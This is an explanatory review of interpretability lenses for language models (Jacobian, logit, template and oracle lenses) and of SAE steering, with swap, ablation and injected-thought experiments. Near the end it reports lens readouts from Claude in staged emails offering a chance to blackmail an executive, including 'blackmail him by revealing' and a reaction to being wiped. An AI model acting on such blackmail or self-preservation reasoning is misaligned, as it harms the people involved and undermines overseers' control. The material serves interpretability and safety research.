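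This happens because the J-lens averages effects on later positions as well as the current one, so a word that will matter ten tokens from now can outrank the next word. It also averages over contexts, which removes effects a concept has only in the current prompt, such as the step from "spider" to "eight" in the toy model.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes the J-lens as favouring directions whose effect grows from layer to layer and stays consistent across later positions and across contexts. An effect that raises a token's score at one position and lowers it at the next mostly cancels in the average, while the effect of a lasting topic adds up. J-lens directions were more consistent in these ways than random directions in all of the several open models measured, which agrees with the theory.

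Gurnee and colleagues regard the poor prediction as "a feature rather than a defect". They argue that the directions that best predict the output are not the ones that best reveal the computation behind it. That seems right, but a random matrix would also predict badly, so poor prediction alone is no evidence that a lens reads hidden steps. The evidence comes from the recovery test and from interventions.

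The J-lens sometimes predicts the model's output better than the logit lens does. *JLence*, a from-scratch reproduction on four open models, measured how often each lens's top token matched the model's own. At layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B, the J-lens matched 10.7% of the time and the logit lens 2.7%. In the middle layers of Gemma-2-9B, the J-lens matched 11% to 14% of the time and the logit lens 6% to 8%, but the logit lens did better near the output. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens did as well as the J-lens or better. Matching the top token is a coarser measure than comparing whole distributions, which may explain part of the difference from Anthropic's result.

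### Where the lenses agree

There would be no reason to fit a J-lens matrix at a depth where the logit lens gave the same readout. Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses by the angle between their directions for the same token and by how often they had the same top token on ordinary text.

| Layers (0–100) | Directions | Readouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 33 | Logit and tuned lens nearly parallel (cosine about 0.9); J-lens almost perpendicular to both | No two lenses agree |
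| About 38 to 58 | J-lens turns towards the logit lens, from a cosine near 0 to about 0.7 | Still little agreement; mostly only the J-lens shows intermediates |
| About 62 to 92 | Not reported separately | J-lens and logit lens converge; tuned lens remains the outlier |
| Last few | All nearly parallel | All show the next token |

Two directions with a cosine of 0.7 can easily differ enough to change which of many thousands of tokens comes first. If both have length 1, the part of one that is perpendicular to the other has length $\sqrt{1 - 0.7^2} \approx 0.71$, which is about as long as the part they share.

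In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens adds the most between about layers 38 and 58. Someone interested only in the later workspace layers could use the logit lens and lose fairly little.

### How much of the gain comes from later tokens?

Nanda attributes most of the J-lens's measured lead to effects on later tokens. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) examined which pairs of positions contribute to the average, using the squared size of the Jacobian from the earlier position to the later one. A small fraction of pairs accounted for most of the total squared size. Some of these pairs linked a position to itself or to a near neighbour, and others involved a few special positions that either influenced many later ones or were influenced by many earlier ones.

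When they built the lens from only the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest values, it recovered intermediate steps considerably better, apparently because most positions contribute noise. They also tried to separate the lens's prediction of nearby tokens from its reading of concepts, either by keeping only each position's effects on itself or by removing those effects. The two abilities improved or worsened together. So later tokens probably matter, as Nanda says, but the lens doesn't seem to divide cleanly into a next-token part and a concept part.

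*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a more elaborate correction, Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens. It sorts the activations at each layer into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and adds up the eight averages with weights that can be negative. It chooses the weights using tasks with a known hidden step, such as identifying the heart when a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. Clusters that give incoherent readouts get little or negative weight. The J++-lens reads hidden steps better than the J-lens, but it is fitted on labeled examples of hidden steps, which are also what the test measures. A fair comparison has to test it on hidden steps of a different kind.

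### Results on open models

Nanda's team repeated the core experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B with its 25-sequence lens and reported the same broad phenomena. Nanda advises choosing prompts that the model can answer without writing out its reasoning. Otherwise, a failed readout may only mean the model never took the step.

*The Jacobian lens*, an interactive web tutorial, provides exact scores for a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Its lens came from 100 passages of Wikipedia text and took about 11 hours to fit on a laptop. The tutorial uses Anthropic's six prompt sets and the same kind of score:

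| Prompt set | J-lens lead in Sonnet 4.5 | J-lens, Qwen3.5-0.8B | Logit lens, Qwen3.5-0.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | Substantial | 0.781 | 0.432 |
| Order of operations | Substantial | 0.638 | 0.242 |
| Multi-step facts | Modest | 0.530 | 0.262 |
| Multilingual | Substantial | 0.484 | 0.265 |
| Association | Modest | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| Poetry | Substantial | 0.039 | 0.031 |

The J-lens again scored highest on all six, but the size of its lead didn't follow the pattern in Sonnet 4.5. On multi-step facts it scored twice as high as the logit lens, while on poetry the two scores were nearly equal and close to zero. A model this small may not plan its rhymes, in which case there was nothing for either lens to find.

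One of the tutorial's examples asks in French for the season after summer. In the middle layers, the J-lens ranked "season" and "summer" near the top, while the logit lens ranked them around 1,000th or lower. Those two words are only translations of words in the prompt, but the model had to work out "autumn", which reached ninth place in the readout at layer 20 of 24. Even so, the model gave "année" ("year") a probability of 67% and the correct answer, "automne", only 2.3%.

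*iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) reports the least favourable results for the J-lens. The researchers used four of the six prompt sets and added a fifth, in which the model handles two tasks at once. They averaged pass@10 over all layers instead of counting a hit at any layer, so a lens scores higher if it shows the intermediate at more layers. On multi-step facts, the J-lens beat the logit lens in all five models in their main comparison. Its smallest lead was in Qwen3-4B (11.5% against 7.8%) and its largest in Qwen3.5-27B (30.9% against 14.0%). But it led in only two of the models, Qwen3.5-9B and OLMo3-7B, when scores were averaged over all five tasks. In Qwen3.5-27B, it scored 12.1% on order of operations, against 34.1% for the logit lens.

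The any-layer rule may therefore partly explain why the J-lens won every comparison in Anthropic's test, though the models and the fitted lenses also differ. For multi-step facts, the J-lens has done better under both scoring methods.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues' own method, iLens, runs the activation through the model's actual remaining layers instead of using a linear approximation, and prevents it from drawing on any other position. It had the best average pass@10 in four of the five models, though the J-lens did better on multi-step facts in two of them. But the remaining layers might themselves derive "Mars" from an activation that held only the clue "fourth planet", so a hit from iLens is weaker evidence that the model had already taken the step at that layer.

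*JLence* tested a prompt that asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, the J-lens ranked "Paris" first by layer 25, with "France" just below it, while the logit lens did not rank "Paris" first until layer 31. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the J-lens ranked "France" first at layer 6 and "Paris" among the top five soon afterwards. However, "Rome", "Venice" and "Italy" also appeared in the middle layers, so the high rank of "Paris" may partly reflect a general topic of European places rather than the model having solved the problem.

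*JLence* reproduced the readouts on all four of its models, but not Anthropic's intervention-based claim that removing or swapping J-lens directions disrupts some kinds of task and leaves others intact.

### Why sparse autoencoders were not in the test

Pass@k needs a ranked list of words, but an SAE returns numbered features with strengths. To score an SAE on the Mars prompt, a researcher has to decide which features count as "Mars". There might be separate features for the planet, space missions and planets in general, and the general "planet" feature might fail to fire because a more specific feature fires in its place. If the researcher searches thousands of features for one that fires on the right prompts, they might find a match by chance. Naming each feature by the tokens it promotes would avoid this choice, but then a low score could be caused by the naming method.

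Even if SAE features had agreed names, their ranks wouldn't be comparable to token ranks. Tenth place among the hundred or so features that might be active is much easier to reach than tenth place in a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. The any-layer rule also requires an SAE at every layer, which is often unavailable. *RepBench* (2026) notes that the public collection it used covers only some layers of Gemma-2-9B-IT at the dictionary size it needed.

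In a fairer test, researchers would choose the features for each concept from text that names it, fix that choice, and then check whether those features fire on prompts where the concept is hidden. They would test every lens on the same yes-or-no decision, at the same false-alarm rate. No published study appears to have done this for hidden intermediates. *RepBench* comes closest, since it scores SAE features and J-lens readouts on the same model, but its 94 targets are capabilities that benchmarks measure. On Gemma-2-9B-IT, the J-lens had an average AUC of 0.658 at the best of three depths (chance is 0.5), while SAE features at their best layer reached at least 0.8 on 23 of the targets. These results can't be ranked because one is an average and the other is a count of successes. Recognising a capability is also a different task from finding an unstated concept, such as the spider in a riddle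 about webs. Gurnee and colleagues compared SAEs with the J-lens as tools for an automated auditor, but those scores also depend on how well the auditor uses them.

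## Does the model use the concept that was read?

A readout can show "spider" even if the model doesn't use that concept to answer the riddle, since the mention of webs could be enough to activate it. Researchers therefore change the concept inside the activation to test whether the answer depends on it.

Researchers can test whether the model uses a concept by adding its direction to the activation (steering), removing it (ablation), or exchanging its strength with that of another concept (a swap). A swap gives the clearest evidence because researchers can predict the specific new answer it should produce. Suppose "spider" is active while the model works out how many legs an animal has. Removing "spider" might spoil the answer just by damaging the activation. If the model uses the concept, swapping "spider" with "ant" should change the answer from eight to six, which damage alone is unlikely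 to do.

### A swap in numbers

Suppose a model with three dimensions has these J-lens vectors at a middle layer:

$$v_{\text{spider}} = (1,\ 0,\ 0), \qquad v_{\text{ant}} = (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$$

The activation is mostly "spider", with a little "ant" and some unrelated content on the third coordinate:

$$h = 0.9\,v_{\text{spider}} + 0.1\,v_{\text{ant}} + (0,\ 0,\ 2) = (0.96,\ 0.08,\ 2)$$

The two vectors overlap, so inner products don't give these strengths. They would give 0.96 for "spider" and 0.64 for "ant". Gurnee and colleagues instead find the two strengths whose weighted sum comes closest to the activation. If $V$ is the matrix with the two vectors as columns and $V^\dagger$ is its pseudoinverse, the strengths are $c = V^\dagger h = (0.9,\ 0.1)$. Exchanging them gives

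$$h' = 0.1\,v_{\text{spider}} + 0.9\,v_{\text{ant}} + (0,\ 0,\ 2) = (0.64,\ 0.72,\ 2)$$

The unrelated content stays at 2. The edit itself is

$$h' - h = (0.9 - 0.1)\,(v_{\text{ant}} - v_{\text{spider}}) = (-0.32,\ 0.64,\ 0)$$

so its size depends on how much stronger "spider" was than "ant". With a "spider" strength of only 0.2, the edit would be an eighth as large, and the swap might fail even if the model did use the concept.

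In the real experiments, Gurnee and colleagues make the swap at every token position and across a band of layers. This edit changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer to the riddle from 8 to 6.

Swaps can change plans as well as facts. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model planned to rhyme with "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." Replacing the planned "fight" with "light" made the line end in "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", so the model was using the planned rhyme before writing it.

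In another test, the model read a series of choices between A and B that ended in A. The prompt said that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and told it to consider repeating or switching its choice. At the end of the prompt, the J-lens showed words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping the J-lens directions for these words changed the answer from A to B in the happy version and from B to A in the sad one.

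Gurnee and colleagues measured how often swaps work on 50 two-step factual questions, picking each replacement at random from the same category as the true intermediate. A swap succeeded if the answer implied by the replacement became the model's top output. This happened in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In all three models, swaps along J-lens directions succeeded more often than swaps along the other lenses' directions. On two-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate also changed the model's output distribution about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing the logit lens's or tuned lens's direction.

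*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) reports a 52% success rate on a similar two-step test with the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, so the basic result isn't unique to Claude.

### Does swapping the animal bring in the number of legs?

The J-lens vector for "spider" might overlap with the one for "8", and the vector for "ant" with the one for "6". The swap would then insert part of the answer directly, and the change from 8 to 6 would not be evidence of an intermediate step.

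If that were the explanation, swapping the intermediates and swapping the answers should work at the same depth. Gurnee and colleagues tried both swaps over different ranges of layers. In the successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier. By the later depth, the model had presumably already computed the answer from the intermediate, so changing the intermediate no longer changed the answer.

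Nanda considered a more elaborate version of the objection, in which a model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might never work out "France". It could instead add a general direction for French things to a direction for capital cities, giving a sum close to "Paris". Swapping "France" would then change the answer by changing the general French direction, but so would swapping "Paris", so the two swaps should be about equally effective. In Claude's workspace layers, swapping the intermediate concept worked considerably better than swapping the answer, which Nanda finds persuasive evidence against this objection. On some prompts in Qwen 3.6 27B, however, his team found the two swaps comparably effective, so the timing argument may not hold for every model or question.

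Arithmetic provides stronger evidence that the model uses the concept, because the same replacement can imply different answers depending on which number it replaces. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the earlier calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and swapped the intermediate 42 for 63, the model's top answer became 70, which is 63 + 7. When they swapped 21 for 63, it became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. If the vector for 63 simply carried an answer with it, both swaps should have produced the same answer. The J-lens also showed the word "doubled" during this calculation, and swapping it for "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

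Swapping didn't work for every part of the calculation. Swapping the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the model probably did the first addition in a form that these vectors don't capture. Swapping the final 7 made the implied answer more likely but didn't make it the top answer.

Another experiment confirmed the timing without using a lens. For each intermediate result in Opus 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations over many prompts where that result had one value, did the same for another value, and added the difference between the two averages at a single layer. This changed the answer only around layer 71 of 100 for the first intermediate result, around layer 79 for the second, and in the last few layers for the final result. The J-lens ranks 21, 42 and 49 first at these same depths.

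### One country swap, many questions

If the model has a general representation of France, replacing it with the one for China should change the answer to any question about France. Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and each time the model gave the answer for China. If the vector worked by carrying an answer, it would have to carry all three, and the model would still have to select the right one for each question.

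They repeated this with countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four items, so there were twelve ordered pairs to swap. They tested each pair with four kinds of question, which makes 48 trials per category and 192 in all. The expected answer ranked first in 76 trials: 42 with countries, 34 with months and animals combined, and none with number words. Doubling the size of the edit raised the total to 101. When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer, but the expected one had often moved up the ranking.

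Success depended on how strongly the original concept was present along its J-lens vector before the swap. This presence was strongest for countries and weakest for number words. The dependence follows from the swap formula, because a weakly present concept produces a small edit. The zero success rate for number words could therefore mean either that the model calculates with small numbers outside the J-space or that it represents them along directions that differ from the J-lens vectors for their names.

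Wang and Reid got almost the same overall success rate on Qwen 3.6 27B, 42% against 40%. *JLence*, the reproduction on smaller models, also found that one France-to-China swap changed the capital, language, continent and currency. It added a control that applied the same swap to a question about Germany, where it should have no effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probability of "Beijing" as Germany's capital stayed near 0.5%, but the swap did affect the answer in two other models. The probability of "Beijing" rose to 72% in Gemma-2-9B-it, and the probability of "Berlin" fell from 48% to 0.8% in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

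Swapping one concept for another could also change related concepts, because their directions can overlap. Suppose the vectors for France and China are $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$, and the vector for Germany is $(0.8,\ 0,\ 0.6)$. An activation with "Germany" at strength 0.9 is then $(0.72,\ 0,\ 0.54)$. Swapping "France" for "China" moves the 0.72 from the France direction to the China direction, which gives $(0,\ 0.72,\ 0.54)$. The edit has replaced the broader concept of a European country with China. A successful swap therefore shows that the model uses something along the named direction, but the concept may be broader than the name.

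### How much of the effect lies in the J-space?

These swaps show that J-lens vectors affect the answer, but other directions for the same concept might work just as well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe direction for each hidden intermediate without using the J-lens. They averaged activations over prompts with different clues to the same intermediate and different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all intermediates. They split each probe direction into a J-space part, made of up to 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part typically explained only 10% to 15% of the direction's variance.

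They then swapped each part separately on 90 two-step questions:

| What they swapped | Answer changed to the expected one |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| The J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

Swapping the J-space part worked as well as swapping the J-lens vectors themselves and more than twice as well as swapping the much larger remainder. In the last condition, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the remainder but held the relevant J-lens strengths at their original values. They interpret the fall from 28% to 6% as evidence that the remainder works mainly by changing the J-space in later layers.

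Another possible explanation is that the original intermediate outweighs the new one, because holding the J-space fixed also keeps the original at its original strength. This could happen even if the remainder can influence the answer independently of the J-space. Under both explanations, the small J-space part has a large influence on the answer, but only the first implies that the rest of the representation depends on that part.

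In a similar experiment on what the model reports, Gurnee and colleagues prompted the model to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When the model was about to output "Soccer", replacing the J-lens vector for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" made it output "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, the replacement word always started outside the model's top ten outputs, and the swap moved it into the top five in 88% of trials.

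They then split directions obtained from prompts such as "Tell me about rugby" into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it worked in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. All the edits had the same magnitude, so a larger J-space edit doesn't explain the difference. With the J-space held fixed, swapping the remainder had no effect.

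### Reporting an injected thought

In the naming task, the model is about to say the word anyway, so Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether it could report a concept that nothing in the text called for. They told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what, if anything, it noticed. When they injected nothing but began its reply with a claim to have detected a thought, its most likely next word was "elephant". The J-lens already showed "elephant" while the model was reading the question, which suggested that the model drew its answer from the activations the lens reads.

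They then added one concept's J-lens vector at every token of the question. The model named the injected concept in most trials. With "lightning", for example, the word appeared only at the point in the reply where the model had to name the thought. The J-space part of a concept's direction worked nearly as well as the J-lens vector, while the remainder produced few correct reports even at several times the strength.

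The injected information clearly reached the report, but the model could have included it without recognising that someone had altered its activations. A J-lens vector makes a word more likely in later text, and the sentence about the implanted thought needs a noun. A general tendency to say "lightning" could show up only in that sentence because the word fits nowhere else.

The result also did not carry over to Qwen 3.6 27B. In Wang and Reid's tests, no injected concept ranked higher than 173rd among the model's possible outputs, although swaps in the naming task succeeded in 69% of trials. In Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that runs the same four layers repeatedly, swaps worked in 124 of 126 naming trials, but none of 97 injected concepts became reportable. So J-lens directions can control what a model is about to output even when the model cannot report an arbitrary concept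 inserted along them.

### Are these effects built into the method?

The J-lens picks directions by their effect on the output, so finding such effects may not mean much. This objection has some force for verbal report. The vector for "rugby" is, by definition, the direction that most increases the score of "rugby" on average, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some relationship with what the model says is expected. The comparison with the remainder is biased in the same way, because it compares directions chosen for their effect on output with whatever is left over.

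The objection is much weaker for two-step questions. The definition links the vector for "ant" to the word "ant", not to "6". The step from "ant" to "6" depends on the prompt, and averaging over prompts is supposed to remove such effects, as it did for "spider" and "eight" in the toy model. The swap detects this step on a prompt where the model uses it.

Wang and Reid tested whether J-lens directions are just so sensitive that changing any of them disrupts the answer, and found that the damage depends on which concept is removed. Qwen 3.6 27B kept 72% of its correct answers when they removed the J-lens direction for the concept in the question, and all of them when they removed the direction for an unrelated word. Removing the ten J-lens directions that best described each activation left 64% of the answers correct, against 97% for ten directions from random words.

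*JLence* didn't find this specificity in Gemma-2-9B-it. Removing 40 J-space directions reduced multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, compared with 31.8% for a random subspace of the same size. The experiment isn't equivalent to Wang and Reid's, because it removed the same 40 directions from every activation, while they chose ten for each activation. Smaller models may also use these directions for so many purposes that any large edit does general damage. Even large models continue some tasks as before when a concept the task seems to need is swapped for another.

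### What a failed intervention means

Nanda expects errors in a J-lens vector to do more harm when researchers use the vector to change a model than when they use it to read one. Suppose the model represents a concept along $(1, 0)$, but the lens gives the direction as $(0.8,\ 0.6)$. If the activation is $(1, 0)$, the measured strength is 0.8, which is low but probably good enough to rank the concept near the top.

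Ablation along the same direction subtracts $0.8 \times (0.8,\ 0.6)$ and leaves

$$(1,\ 0) - (0.64,\ 0.48) = (0.36,\ -0.48)$$

More than a third of the concept is still there, and the edit has added an unrelated component on the second coordinate. Removing the concept completely requires subtracting 1.25 times the lens direction, which leaves $(0,\ -0.75)$. The unrelated component is then three quarters as large as the original concept. So a stronger edit, including a swap at double strength, can make an intervention work while also doing more damage.

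Later layers can also restore what an edit removed. Wang and Reid observed this in Ouro-2.6B, a model that runs the same 48 layers four times. When they removed a concept's direction during the second pass only, the model kept all 42 of its correct answers. When they removed it in every remaining pass, the model kept 71% of them. The concept mattered to the answers, but after the single-pass edit, the later passes recomputed it from the text.

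Swaps in Ouro showed the same recovery. The expected answer came first in 21% of trials when the swap was made only in the second pass, compared with 38% when it continued through all remaining passes. In the failed trials, the expected answer rose to a median rank of 7 at the end of the second pass and then fell to 44, while the original answer returned to first place. An ordinary transformer doesn't repeat its layers, but its later layers can still attend to the earlier text. This is a good reason to apply a swap at every position and over many layers, and to treat a failure at a single layer as weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

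A swap also removes the old concept and adds the new one at once, so its success doesn't show which change was responsible. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* tests the changes separately, using delete-only and add-only versions of each swap across 1,200 pairs of questions. It gives the added concept the strength measured in the unedited partner question, so the researchers can't tune it to make the swap succeed.

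### Testing the features of a sparse autoencoder

An SAE is trained only to reconstruct activations, so a feature can accurately describe an activation without affecting the model's answer. Each feature therefore needs its own causal test.

The usual way to steer with an SAE is to fix one feature's strength at a chosen value $\alpha$. The researcher leaves the other features as they are and adds back the part of the activation that the SAE failed to rebuild. The whole procedure simplifies to

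$$h' = h + (\alpha - f_i(h))\,d_i$$

so it only moves the activation along the feature's own direction. In the earlier toy example, "spider" was feature 1, with direction $(0, 1)$ and strength 0.9. Setting its strength to zero changes the activation from $(0.1,\ 0.9)$ to $(0.1,\ 0)$.

*AxBench* (2025) tested how well this kind of steering makes a model write about a chosen concept. It found that even simple baselines did better than SAEs, and that just asking the model to include the concept did much better. The benchmark gives the model ordinary instructions while steering it towards a concept such as baseball. Another language model then scores each response from 0 to 2 on fluency, on following the instruction and on including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a zero on any of them gives zero, as when steering fills the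 text with baseball but ruins the grammar.

Some of that poor result came from choosing the wrong features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) looked for SAE features in Gemma-2-9B-it whose activity matched the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches and chose a steering strength for each feature, whereas *AxBench* had used one strength for all. On several sites, their features did about as well as LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of extra weights. Prompting still had the highest overall score, but its lead over the features in including the concept had mostly closed.

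Jørgensen and Hansen also steered with 100 random features, using their existing labels from Neuronpedia, and got results close to the original poor ones. When selecting their own features, they had also checked whether each one affects the output, but dropping that check made little difference. Most features that matched a topic well in text also promoted it. This is encouraging for SAEs, but it applies to the 50 best matches and not to a typical feature.

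Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, combined many SAE features into one steering direction. They compared this with the average difference between activations for desired and undesired outputs, and with the direction of a linear probe. The table gives success rates, using the best of four SAE methods for each task:

| Model and task | No steering | Average difference | Probe | Best SAE method | Best with neighbours added |
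|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, knowledge conflicts | 38.1% | 63.6% | 65.4% | 70.0% | 71.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 38.2% | 45.0% | 47.6% | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Llama-2-7B, detoxification | 62.8% | 67.9% | 71.4% | 80.8% | 85.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, knowledge conflicts | 41.1% | 60.3% | 42.4% | 59.8% | 60.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B, sentiment | 38.5% | 42.5% | 44.8% | 50.0% | 50.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, detoxification | 62.5% | 70.8% | 63.5% | 73.8% | 75.5% |

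The SAE methods did best on five of the six tasks, although picking the best of four for each task favours them somewhat. The last column shows the results when Liu and colleagues also included features with directions similar to the top-ranked ones. They also found that a feature's statistical score did not reliably predict its steering effect. When they replaced half of a set of 100 top-ranked features with random lower-ranked ones, some of the new sets worked better. They attribute this to feature splitting, which can leave some parts of a useful concept with low scores.

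These benchmarks measure whether a direction can change behaviour, not whether the model normally uses it. Jørgensen and Hansen chose steering strengths between 100 and 575 based on how well the steered text scored, rather than how strongly the feature activates in ordinary text. A model steered hard enough towards baseball may write about baseball even if the baseball feature plays little part in how it usually answers questions about the sport.

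Attribution comes closer to measuring how the model normally uses a feature. It multiplies the feature's strength on a prompt by the rate at which the answer's score changes as the feature gets stronger. In the toy model, feature 1 had strength 0.9, and on the prompt about legs each unit of it raised the score of "eight" by 0.8, so its attribution was 0.72. On the prompt about body sections, where a stronger "spider" lowered the score of "eight", its attribution was −0.72. One backward pass gives these estimates for every feature. However, the estimates rely on a feature's effect shrinking in proportion to its strength, so researchers need to check the important features by removing them.

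Such checks can provide evidence that a feature contributes to an answer, but they don't establish that the model needs it to reach that answer. In the truth-probe experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, removing the features that both the probe and the model's answer relied on left most answers unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues also tested a single feature that the J-lens linked to "fake" and "fraud". When they suppressed it, Claude called a staged scenario a test in 10 of 50 responses, down from 28. The feature evidently affects what the model says about the scenario, but we can't tell from the count whether the model no longer recognises the test or has only stopped mentioning it.

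## How fine-grained and how readable are the outputs?

The logit lens and the Jacobian lens describe an activation with tokens, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes it with learned directions. A person can read a token immediately, but the lenses can only use tokens in the model's vocabulary. An SAE can have a feature for anything that recurs in activations, including things that take a phrase to name, but someone has to work out what each feature means.

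A one-token vocabulary leaves out more concepts in some subjects than in others. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) found that, in models based on Qwen, 43 of 48 emotions had a single-token name, but only 15 of 136 mathematical concepts did. A lens that works well for tracking a model's apparent emotions could therefore be much less informative about its mathematical reasoning.

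### When a word has several tokens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read staged emails that gave it an opportunity to blackmail an executive. The J-lens showed "black" and "ext", the latter presumably the start of "extortion". For a question with photosynthesis as an unstated intermediate step, its closest output was "phot".

The lens shows the first piece of a word because the model would have to write that piece first. The rest is harder to detect because a change in the activation can make the rest of "photosynthesis" likely only at a position that follows "phot", which is rare in ordinary text. If the spider riddle were about a tarantula, and the tokenizer split the word into "tar" and "antula", the readout might show "tar", which a reader could easily mistake for the road material.

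Gurnee and colleagues tested the J-lens on 126 multi-step questions whose intermediate answers were one to four tokens long. The J-lens often ranked one-token intermediates in its top ten, but its success fell sharply for longer ones. Averaging the scores of all the tokens in a name didn't help. Swapping one intermediate for another also became less reliable as they got longer. For example, exchanging the directions for "tch" and "beeth" did not change the model's answer about Tchaikovsky's nationality to Beethoven's.

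The first piece can still be a useful clue. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* found that the first tokens of longer names remained readable in five open models. Given the correct first token and the original prompt, the models completed the name exactly in 89.9% of cases. A person who has read the emails would also guess "blackmail" from "black", but that guess relies partly on the emails, so the readout provides less independent evidence than a full word would.

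### A question that is one token in Chinese

Nanda's team found a case where the tokenizer made an unusual concept readable. They fitted a J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, whose vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens, some of which express a whole phrase. After "the drummer boy marched in line," followed by a line break, the readout showed 什么意思 ("what meaning") and similar tokens, then shortly afterwards "song" or "poem". The line looks like prose until the break suggests verse. When the team added text that made the genre clear, the Chinese tokens became much less common and the genre appeared earlier.

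The researchers identified four such tokens, with meanings like "what does it mean" and "this sentence". These also appeared in crossword clues, wordplay and other ambiguous text, and much less often in Wikipedia articles. The researchers call them meta-tokens because they seem to describe something the model is doing rather than the subject of the text. Steering against them made the model worse at identifying what kind of text it was reading. This result is preliminary, since steering can also harm the model's performance in general.

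The team suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies contain similar representations. If so, the J-lens could not show them as single entries, because English has no one-token equivalent of "what does this mean". Two models in much the same state could then give different readouts only because their tokenizers differ.

### The template lens

Gurnee and colleagues propose two ways to extend the J-lens to longer names. The simpler one, the template lens, replaces J-lens vectors with a direction for each word in a list of about 12,700 common words. For each word, they had Claude write short passages that never use the word and stop just before it would appear. They ran the model on these passages and averaged its activations at the last position.

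Let $\mu_w$ be this average for word $w$, $\mu$ the average over all the passages, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the activations. The direction for $w$ is

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

where $\lambda$ is a small number that keeps the inversion stable. Multiplying by the inverse covariance gives more weight to directions that rarely vary. Suppose that activations just before "blackmail" differ from the average by $(1,\ 0.5)$, that the two coordinates vary independently, and that their variances are 4 and 0.25. Ignoring $\lambda$, the template is $(0.25,\ 2)$. The second coordinate moved less, but it so rarely moves that far that it is better evidence for the word.

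This looks quite different from averaging Jacobians, but under idealised conditions the two methods agree. Let $g(x)$ be the probability that the next word is $w$, given the activation $x$. If activations have a Gaussian distribution, Stein's lemma gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(x)] = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[g(x)(x-\mu)]$$

The left side is the average effect that a small change in the activation has on the probability of saying $w$, which is approximately what the J-lens measures. The expectation on the right equals the overall probability of $w$ times $\mu_w - \mu$, so the right side points in the same direction as the template. Real activations aren't Gaussian, and the next word depends on more than one activation, so the match is only approximate.

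The template lens recovered "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words, and its success rate was roughly the same for intermediates of one to four tokens. Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer from "Russian" to "German", and the reverse swap also worked. In one test on one-token intermediates, the template lens was slightly worse than the J-lens at reading and slightly better at swaps. Another test found the opposite, so there is probably little difference between the two lenses on these intermediates.

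Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes shows the answer too early, because it also learns from whatever usually accompanies an upcoming word. It is also less reliable in the final layer, where the next word the model wrote, when it was in the list, appeared in the top ten only 67% of the time. Some words ranked high on many transcripts where they seemed irrelevant, and Gurnee and colleagues removed them from the list. Each template takes a few hundred runs of the model. The list has to be fixed in advance, so a concept left out of it can't appear.

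### The oracle lens

The second extension, the oracle lens, produces phrases without a fixed list. Gurnee and colleagues first trained one model, the reconstructor, to turn any phrase into a template-like direction. They then froze the reconstructor and used reinforcement learning to train another model, the oracle, to generate phrases from an activation. The oracle's reward depends on how well a non-negative sum of the phrases' directions rebuilds the activation.

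On the blackmail emails, where the J-lens had shown "black", the oracle lens returned "blackmail him by revealing" and "personal leverage over him". On some faulty code, it returned "delete keys while iterating", which identifies the bug. At most positions, its phrases resembled a continuation of the text, but at line breaks, full stops and the ends of messages, they were more often comments on the situation. For example, after the time stamp on an email announcing that the AI would be wiped, one phrase was "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". When the researchers let the model continue from the same point, it wrote only ordinary continuations, such as "2 hours ago".

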